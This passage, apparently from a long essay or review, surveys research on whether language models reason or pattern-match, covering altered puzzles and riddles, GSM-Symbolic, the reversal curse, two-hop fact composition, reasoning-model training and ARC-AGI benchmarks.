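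The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles. When a puzzle had one extra complication, such as a string that ran backward, people averaged only 36 percent and GPT-4 averaged 27 percent. People also did much worse on these puzzles when symbols replaced the letters. So people cope well with an unfamiliar alphabet when the puzzle is easy, but less well when they have more to keep track of.

Lewis and Mitchell found a clearer difference with grids of digits, in which the test-taker has to work out a rule, such as "each row repeats one digit", and fill in the blank. With the blank in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0 percent and people scored 71.5. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 scored 47.7 percent and people scored 77.1. GPT-4 went from 9.5 points ahead of people to 29.4 points behind, a shift of about 39 points, even though it could always locate the blank in a simple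 grid.

One possible reason is that filling a blank in the last position means predicting what comes next in the text, which is what models are trained to do. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, which scored 79.2 percent. It seems to have learned a structure that depended on the layout but not on the digits, which is more than surface matching but less than a general grasp of the rule.

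In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and his colleagues replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the models failed because they had trouble counting. The puzzles used a shuffled alphabet and sometimes required moving two places along it. When GPT-4 could run code to count positions, it did about as well as people. Trouble with counting is a good explanation for those puzzles, but it fits the simplest ones less well, because models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked directly. It also doesn't explain why moving a blank should matter.

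Lewis and Mitchell didn't test reasoning models or let models write out steps, and Lewis told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that newer reasoning models might do better. Some evidence points that way. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) wrote new puzzles that link words to symbols. For example, if a square is "C C C", a rectangle "c c c" and a circle "C C", an oval should be "c c". The best models matched people on several versions of the puzzles, and the best one beat people on puzzles that required combining two properties. But shuffling the lines or adding an irrelevant one hurt the models' performance more than people's, a difference that didn't show up in their equal scores on the standard puzzles.

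### A few small kiwis

Many language models do well on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and used each to make 50 versions with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, especially when the numbers changed, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary model.

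Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and significantly for o1-preview. Most models still did badly after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

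The model may have subtracted the five small kiwis because a number that comes after "but" in a school problem usually has to be subtracted. This seems likelier than the model guessing that the writer wanted to leave them out, since the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has. Children learn from the same kind of problem, so some of them might subtract the five as well, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any. They conclude that the models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning, but a drop in accuracy can't support that conclusion without a human comparison. Irrelevant content sways people too, as the question about stew and a stove showed.

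GSM-Symbolic also tested longer problems, and each added clause reduced accuracy by more than the one before. The paper treats this as evidence against reasoning, because the number of steps grows only steadily. But the steps aren't equally hard. In its example about the cost of a phone call, one added clause lowers the price after 25 minutes. The next takes 25 percent off any bill over $10, which requires a comparison and a percentage. The later studies described below used other kinds of problems, so they don't show whether newer models still wrongly subtract the small kiwis from the total.

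### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Another way to alter a problem is to keep the rules and make it bigger. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take at least seven moves and ten take at least 1,023.

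The Apple researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that doesn't reason at length. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers took this to mean that reasoning models start failing at larger puzzle sizes but share the same basic limits.

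*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within weeks of the paper it criticizes. One of its two human authors thanks Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The comment argues that the test measured how much a model could write out rather than how well it could reason, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

The second complaint is right. In River Crossing, *N* actor-agent pairs must cross in a boat that holds *k* people, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the puzzle can be solved if and only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Six pairs therefore cannot cross in a boat for three, so a model's failure to solve that case is no evidence about its reasoning. Apple's revised version uses fewer than six pairs.

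The complaint about writing is harder to settle. A model that knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, got each move right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrected its mistakes would solve ten disks about 36 percent of the time and twelve disks less than 2 percent of the time. Its accuracy would collapse even though it understood the method equally well in both cases. The *Comment* therefore recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves.

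Reliable execution is still part of skilled work, though, and lack of room can't explain every failure. The revised Apple paper adds a test on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap sides. With ten checkers a side, this takes only 120 moves. The Apple team didn't test people, and few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. The results show that models of early 2025 couldn't carry out long procedures reliably, but not that they lacked the procedures.

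### Riddles without the trick

The most recent comparison with people uses riddles. For example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the solver has to explain how that is possible. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave both versions, 60 questions in all, to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 people from Princeton University's participant pool, who each answered six questions on paper with no time limit. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made sense. To test memory, they gave the models the first 40 percent of each genuine riddle and asked them to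 continue it word for word.

| | Genuine riddles right (%) | Altered riddles right (%) | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
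| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

Altering the riddles had opposite effects on people and models. About 91 percent of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is what we would expect if models were recalling answers.

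But a model that remembers a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, yet Claude got about a third of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86 percent. Gemini must have been better at detecting when the remembered answer no longer fitted.

The comparison also favors people, because they probably hadn't heard most of the original riddles. They solved only half of them, and the researchers excluded eight answers from people who had heard the riddle before. Someone who doesn't know that the horse is called Friday can't give that answer by mistake when the riddle is altered. By the formula above, the models' extra drop is about 64 points, but some of that comes from comparing models that know the riddles with people who don't. A better control group would learn the original riddles first.

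The models also had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, without extended reasoning beforehand. People could take as long as they liked. The study therefore measures a model's first response, and a reasoning model might catch the mistake while writing out its steps.

A wrong answer may even come from a reasonable guess that the question contains a mistake. There is little reason to ask how a cowboy can arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday, because Monday is three days after Friday. A reader who knows the riddle might decide that the other person had misremembered it, and answer the version they meant.

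Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that it is rational to expect a trick because questions in this form nearly always have one. They reply that the models still aren't assessing the question as written. That is a fair reply to this objection, but a model that took the wording for a mistake would have assessed the question as written and found it odd. The memory results don't rule this out, since a model could take the wording for a mistake only if it had learned the original. Researchers could test this by telling the models that the wording is deliberate.

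### When everyday logic and textbook logic disagree

The riddles led models to look for a trick in a plain question. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) found that reasoning models made roughly the opposite mistake. The study gave models 200 short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. In 80 of them, textbook logic and everyday judgment agree. For example, if it is raining, and rain makes the ground wet, then the ground is wet. All four reasoning models answered all 80 correctly.

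In the other 120, textbook logic and everyday judgment disagree. Textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Since 2 + 2 isn't 5, it counts "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside" as true. Hardly anyone would accept that in conversation. On arguments that textbook logic allows but everyday judgment rejects, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer only 2.5 to 22.5 percent of the time.

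The reasoning models did slightly better on arguments that people accept but standard logic doesn't. For example, if someone says you may have cake or fruit, you would conclude that you may have cake. The reasoning models gave the everyday answer 12 to 40 percent of the time. Three ordinary models that wrote out their steps gave it 48 to 93 percent of the time on these arguments and 25 to 67 percent of the time on arguments like the one about the blue car.

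The training that produces reasoning models seems to be partly responsible. Ozeki and colleagues tested reasoning and ordinary versions of two model families, Olmo and Qwen. In both families, the reasoning version followed everyday judgment less often. That makes sense if developers train reasoning models mostly on math and science problems whose answers a program can check.

These answers aren't necessarily errors. A logic teacher who asks whether a conclusion follows would want the textbook answer, and the basic question didn't specify the everyday sense. It is more revealing that the models often failed to give the everyday answer even when the instructions asked for it. When told to consider what people would naturally infer, the two OpenAI models gave the everyday answer only about half the time, and the other two did so about 75 percent of the time. When told to use strict formal logic,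 all four gave the textbook answer at least 92 percent of the time.

The study had no human group. Its everyday answers come from the literature on logic and language, and the researchers say that somebody still needs to check them against people's judgments. Most would probably match those judgments, but some are debatable, such as the claim that "you may take the train" implies that you may also not take it. The study also tested only small open models, so the leading systems may behave differently.

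### What it means when a gap closes

When a model's accuracy drops on altered problems, researchers still have to rule out the possibility that the new problems are harder, or that the model has trouble counting, lacks room to write or reads the question differently. When a newer model's accuracy no longer drops, it is similarly hard to tell whether the model learned a more abstract method or trained on more variations. Fascendini and colleagues print all 30 altered riddles with their answers, so any model trained after June 2026 may have seen them, just as later models may have seen the altered Monty Hall problem that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023.

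The number-base results suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. GPT-4 did better in base 8, which is common in text, than in base 9, which is rare. If newer models improve mainly on common variations, wider training is the likelier cause. If they improve as much on rare variations, including new, unpublished ones, they have probably learned something more general.

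## Can models combine facts they learned separately?

An altered problem gives the solver all the necessary information in the question. Discoveries of the kind Patel asked about require facts that the question leaves out and that the model learned from different documents. Researchers usually test an easier task, in which the question indicates which facts to connect. They teach a model two facts separately, or choose two it already knows, and then ask a question that requires both.

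How well a model combines two facts it learned separately depends heavily on whether it is allowed to write out steps first or must find and join both in a single pass through its layers.

### The reversal curse

Language models can have trouble using even a single fact in a new way. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't reverse a fact this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small set of new text about invented people, with 30 wordings of each fact. One fact was that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne.

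The model was trained on text that gave a person's description before the name. When a question gave the description, the model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time. When a question gave the name, it produced the right description 0.1 percent of the time. The model did no better at reversing facts it had learned with the name first, as a question giving the description made the right name no more probable than a random one.

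Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities and collected 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, GPT-4 named the child in only 33 percent of them. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name her son when given her name. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

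Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the problem is how training stores the fact rather than the logic. Training on a sentence that begins "Tom Cruise's mother is" teaches a model to predict the name that follows, but it doesn't teach the model what follows "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". People have a mild form of the same problem. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

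Changing how models are trained reduces the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, keeping names intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversed questions than ordinarily trained models.

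### Two facts and one question

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between them. But a right answer doesn't prove that a model used the bridge, since plenty of text mentions *Imagine* and Ono together. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes several such shortcuts. To exclude them, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also an easy guess because Johansson is American.

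Invented facts give tighter control. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, sets of fictional facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. In one set, Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the question is where Russ's spouse was born. They made 693 sets and trained the models on two-step questions about 450 of them, so that the models could learn what the task required. On the remaining 243, the models had learned each fact separately and usually answered correctly if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they answered at once.

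One possible reason is that the facts are stored in the wrong order inside the network. If layer 20 retrieves the name John Lennon but layer 10 stores who he married, the network gets the name too late to look up his wife. Balesni and colleagues tried storing the first facts in early layers and the second facts in later ones, but this didn't help. Training the network to represent the connecting name, such as John Lennon, internally didn't help either.

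The models had some success under easier conditions. They could sometimes answer at once when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only one was new. In a test of the last condition, Balesni and colleagues taught a model that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for a property of that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly. It knew the older fact only about 65 percent of the time, so its score was roughly a third of what it would have achieved by combining the facts perfectly.

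Balesni and colleagues suggest why writing out the intermediate step helps. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. A model that answers without writing the name has to use the output form as an input, and the two forms may not match inside the network. When the model writes "Hay" first, the name enters the first layer as an ordinary word, as it did in training.

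### A hidden fact in thousands of examples

Models can combine information during training as well as when they answer. In the main experiment of *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from an unnamed place, "City 50337", to known cities. One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so each distance alone revealed little about where the place was. No training document identified City 50337 as Paris, but the model could often say that it was in France, or which foods people eat there, without writing out any reasoning steps.

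In the other four tasks, models had to work out how biased a coin was from individual flips, identify a function from pairs of inputs and outputs, identify a mixture of two functions, and find the values of hidden variables. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a related finding, that models can describe behaviour that researchers have trained them to display.

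A model could identify Paris from scattered distances but not Hay's birthplace from two plain sentences, probably because the thousands of distance examples all concerned the same label, "City 50337". Training could reduce the errors on all of them by giving that label the properties of Paris, and a question about the city's food then took only one lookup. Connecting the facts about Russ and Hay would not have reduced errors in training, because the model could learn each fact perfectly on its own. The Paris result also required 5,045 examples for each hidden city, and the clues to a new discovery are seldom that plentiful.

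### Does scale strengthen the ability?

Researchers call the share of two-step questions that a model misses despite knowing both steps the compositionality gap. Ofir Press and colleagues measured it in the GPT-3 family in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth:

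| Model | Answered | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | at once | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | at once | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | at once | 74 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | at once | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | at once | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | after reasoning | 31 |
| GPT-4o | at once | 49 |
| o4-mini | after reasoning | 18 |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap didn't shrink between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models may have reached some correct answers without combining facts. When a small Llama model gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the director's name inside the model.

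*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent large comparison, tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off. For questions about real facts, it used a chain of facts only if the model knew every fact in it. Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, missed 36 to 63 percent of two-step questions and at least 88 percent of questions with four steps or more. Their two-step miss rates were about the same as those of large 2024 models in Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, although the questions were different.

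The decline is also steeper than in the worked model of memory against connection. A model that makes each connection 64 percent of the time should complete all three connections in a four-fact chain about 26 percent of the time, more than twice the best result here.

All three models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Even with invented names and 16 decoy chains, they correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94 percent of three-step ones. But on six-step questions, the best model scored 29 percent. When the six facts appeared with their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and memory, they scored 36 to 71 percent. These results suggest that the models' difficulty is mostly in combining facts stored in their weights.

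Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, conclude that models have trouble combining facts, not looking them up. Even with the facts in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model failed 89 percent of the questions whose parts it could answer. That figure is based on only 36 questions, however, and the paper's own breakdown adds up to 28 failures, or 78 percent. The kind of question matters too. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links from a given one. The three large models answered correctly only 9 to 40 percent of the time, even with every link in the prompt. Unlike a chain, such a network offers several next steps from each point, and the model also has to rule out shorter routes.

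Yu and colleagues also found that training can matter as much as size. They compared models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions such as which of two events came first, using only facts the models recalled reliably. Qwen3, trained with rewards for right answers, failed none of 17 questions. DeepHermes, trained to imitate written reasoning, failed 9 of 19. The two started from different base models, so training may not explain the whole difference. Letting the models write out steps reduced failures by a factor of three to five.

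Results with written steps also tend to improve from one generation to the next. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports the accuracy of Gemini models with unlimited thinking on four-step questions. Gemini 2 Flash scored 35 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 49 percent, although Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30 percent. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026 with reasoning turned off, so they don't show whether those models still have the gap.

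### Why the second step fails

Models often find the intermediate answer to a two-step question but not the final one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models could recall nearly every fact in 20 two-step chains but completed only 11 or 12 of the chains with the first wording of the questions. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model would typically answer "Denmark". *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that as models get larger, they improve at the first step but hardly at all at the second.

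To look for the cause, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact separately, but two-step questions about only some of them. The model later answered new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a question in training, even if the first fact had never been part of a two-step question. It failed if the second fact had appeared only in isolation.

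Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers had identified the bridge correctly, but the upper layers had never learned to look up facts. When the network learned a single fact, the lower layers found the answer, and the upper layers only had to turn it into a word. The researchers then built a network that passes its results through the same layers twice. It could answer the questions that the first network had failed, because the second pass used layers that had learned to look up facts. A model that writes out an intermediate step does much the same thing outside the network.

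*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar limit. Models memorised single facts about people perfectly, but whatever their size, they did no better than chance on two-step questions about people who had never appeared in combined facts during training.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traced the problem in models of ordinary size. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model can state this, but when asked who leads her country, it may name the head of state of her old one. Shi found that the model looks up the leader using the country represented in its middle layers, whereas fine-tuning mostly takes effect near the output, where the model produces its answer. The middle layers still represent her country as the old one.

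Shi therefore added a term to the training objective:

‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

Here *h* is the network's internal state after reading "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and *e* is its state after reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Reducing this term makes the two states more alike. Shi tested the method on 213 questions whose answers didn't appear in the new facts. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 30 percent of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 71 percent after Shi's method. On the same chains, the model had answered only 54 percent using facts from its original training. Shi used no two-step questions in training.

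That is strong evidence that the form in which a fact is stored affects whether a model can use it. But storage doesn't explain every failure. When Shi put a perfect copy of the bridge into the original Qwen model, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 51 to 68 percent, though the models in the study had learned 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. So the second lookup sometimes failed even with the right input. The method also requires a phrase for each kind of fact and assumes the model has already learned the bridge.

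### From recognition to step-by-step inference

If models learn steps separately, they need a way to join them into longer arguments. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) use a de Bruijn graph to explain how written reasoning could do this. Each node in the graph is a short run of recent tokens, and each arrow adds one token and drops the oldest.

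Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, and the next token depends only on the last two. We can draw this as a graph with four nodes, AA, AB, BA and BB, where each arrow represents adding a token. From AB, adding A leads to BA and adding B leads to BB. Each node has two arrows leaving it, so there are eight arrows. There are 1,024 ways to add ten tokens to AB, but they all use only those eight arrows, so a model that has learned the arrows can produce sequences it has never seen.

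With *V* tokens and a memory of *c* tokens, the full graph has *V*ᶜ nodes and *V*ᶜ⁺¹ arrows. Nadgir and colleagues remove some arrows so that no path loops and every path ends at an answer. They prove that, on average, a learner needs at most |*E*|/*ε* random examples to see every arrow in all but a fraction *ε* of the paths, where |*E*| is the number of arrows. Covering 95 percent of the paths therefore takes, on average, at most 20 times as many examples as there are arrows. In their experiments, small transformers learned over 95 percent of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

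Real problems seldom depend only on the last few words, but a model can make them do so by writing down where it has got to. To solve −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122, it can subtract 10 and write −4(2*x* + 13) = −132. It can then ignore everything before that line. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve such equations:

- When it wrote the new equation after every step, it got 97.3 percent right.
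- When it wrote the steps but never the resulting equation, it got 58.7 percent right.
- When it gave only the answer, it got 56.4 percent right.

Steps without intermediate results were therefore almost useless. The model seems to have recognised the likely answer from the whole problem, and 16.6 percent of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. Nadgir and colleagues call this end of the range pattern recognition, a narrower use of the phrase than elsewhere in the debate. This model was less affected by random steps the researchers inserted, whereas the model that wrote every equation tended to carry an error forward.

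In a test of whether this applies to ordinary reasoning, Qwen3 models had access to only the question and their most recent tokens. With a window about a tenth as long as the average solution, the models kept roughly 90 percent of their accuracy on grade-school problems and 80 percent on harder mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept only 65 percent. Much of these models' reasoning is therefore local, although they always had access to the question.

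The theory also has a limit that matters for discovery. The transformers could join steps efficiently only when the text showed that the steps fitted together. The researchers disguised the graph by changing the meaning of the tokens from one block to the next. Although the underlying structure stayed the same, the transformers didn't find it and needed many more examples.

### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

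Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, so it would help to know whether that training creates new abstractions. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied this in noughts and crosses, a game small enough to list every position and its best moves. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding legal or optimal moves. After training, the models chose the best move 27 to 76 percent of the time, up from 0.4 to 8 percent.

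Nagar and Tan then examined the models' internal activity at several points during training, using a tool that separates it into features. In the best model, the stage of the game became much more prominent in the middle layers, but symmetry and strategic situations, such as having to block an opponent, did not. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57 percent of the time. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent when boards were drawn in text characters instead of described in words.

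The researchers conclude that the models learned to make better use of information already in the prompt and didn't develop higher-level reasoning. The results on symmetry and drawn boards support this. The evidence about strategy is less clear, because simple classifiers could already recover some information about strategy before training, and a model could improve by using that information better. The classifiers scored between about 0.69 and 0.86 on strategy and symmetry, where 0.5 is guessing, and training didn't change those scores.

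Nagar and Tan also took measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They acknowledge that this would miss reasoning in the written steps, where models are best at combining facts. The models were tiny, and the researchers tested for only seven properties, most of which they chose in advance.

### Moving a procedure from graphs to words

A model can also fail to connect a method it knows with a new problem. Suppose boiling potatoes takes 20 minutes, chopping herbs takes five, and then mixing them takes three. With enough cooks, the dish takes 23 minutes, because the herbs can be ready before the potatoes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, February 2026) presents problems like this as ordinary text, a graph of tasks and computer code. The same procedure, finding the longest path, solves all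 three versions.

Models trained on one version usually improved a lot on that version but didn't reliably improve on the others. A model trained only on graphs often added up all the times in a text problem, which gives 28 minutes in the example. Larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

However, when Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on graphs and then on text, it solved 78.2 percent of the text problems, as many as GPT-4o. It solved 69.8 percent after the same amount of training on text alone, and 43.1 percent when it trained on text first and graphs second. So the model had learned something useful from the graphs but needed practice to apply it to text. Lin and colleagues say that people transfer procedures with far less practice, but they base this on earlier psychology research and didn't test people on these problems.

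### Storing, retrieving or not looking

The reversal curse is mainly a weakness in how models store facts, because changing how a model trains largely removes it. Failures on two-step questions are harder to classify. Shi's results show that ordinary fine-tuning stores new facts in a form that later lookups can't use, but some retrieval failures remained even with a perfect bridge. Writing out the steps avoids much of both problems, because each lookup then starts from words, as it did in training.

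But writing helps only if the model knows what to look up. From a question about Russ's spouse, it can tell that it should start with the spouse, but a question about treating Raynaud's doesn't mention blood viscosity or fish oil. In the business-school experiment, most models almost never used the right story without a hint, even with both in the context window. So for a model that can write before answering, the bigger weakness is probably that nothing prompts it to look, though this evidence comes from older models.

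The way a model stores facts could also make the search harder. An article reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous trains a model to go from fish oil to viscosity. Someone starting from Raynaud's has to go from viscosity to fish oil, and a model that was trained on the fact in only one direction may not find it even when searching for it.

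## Can models learn unfamiliar games as people do?

A model asked about Raynaud's has to find the right facts in a huge store, but stored facts are of little use in a game that nobody has played before. The player has to work out the rules by trying things. François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, built the ARC-AGI tests around this kind of situation. He published the first version in 2019, and ARC Prize, a foundation he helped start, has released two more. Each version came with a prediction about what pattern matchers lack, and models have since proved much of each prediction wrong.

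### Two sets of grid puzzles

The first two versions consist of Chollet's grid puzzles, in which the test-taker works out a hidden rule from a few before-and-after pairs. In an easy one, the "before" grids might hold several shapes and the "after" grids only the largest. Memorised answers don't help with a new rule, and methods that need a lot of data can't learn it from so few examples.

If that was right, language models shouldn't have improved much at ARC-AGI-1 just by growing, and for years they didn't. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising step and said that all intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles but not on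 the test puzzles.

The prediction did hold for models that answer without reasoning at length. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that such models still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. The theorems on written steps suggest why. Finding a hidden rule means proposing one, trying it on every example and starting again if it fails, which is hard to fit into one pass through a network.

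ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People averaged 60 percent and o3 scored 3 percent, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The winner of the 2025 public contest, which limits computing power, reached 24 percent (*ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's 2026 technical report). By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). In December Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25 percent, using open models and no internet connection, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

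The foundation suspects that practice explains some of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included green as the colour for the number 3 and magenta for 6. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt included no mention of ARC or a colour code. Gemini's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, which is a form of contamination even if it included none of the private puzzles.

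A large memory doesn't seem necessary for these puzzles, however. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate researchers measured in small language models, the network could store about 34 megabytes.

### Games without instructions

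ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the earlier puzzles with games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out from the results what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the games draw only on basic ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

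The foundation predicted that models would fail at exploring and setting their own goals. It also expected that a system able to finish a game would still need far more moves than a person.

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play for 90 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. It therefore describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, which is easy to misread as meaning that everyone finished them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42 percent. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The commenter momom2 accuses the foundation of choosing measures that guarantee people a high score. That's a fair complaint about the slogan "100 percent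 human, under 1 percent AI", although people were far ahead of AI in March by any reasonable measure.

The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* moves and a model takes *a*, the model earns

(*h* / *a*)²

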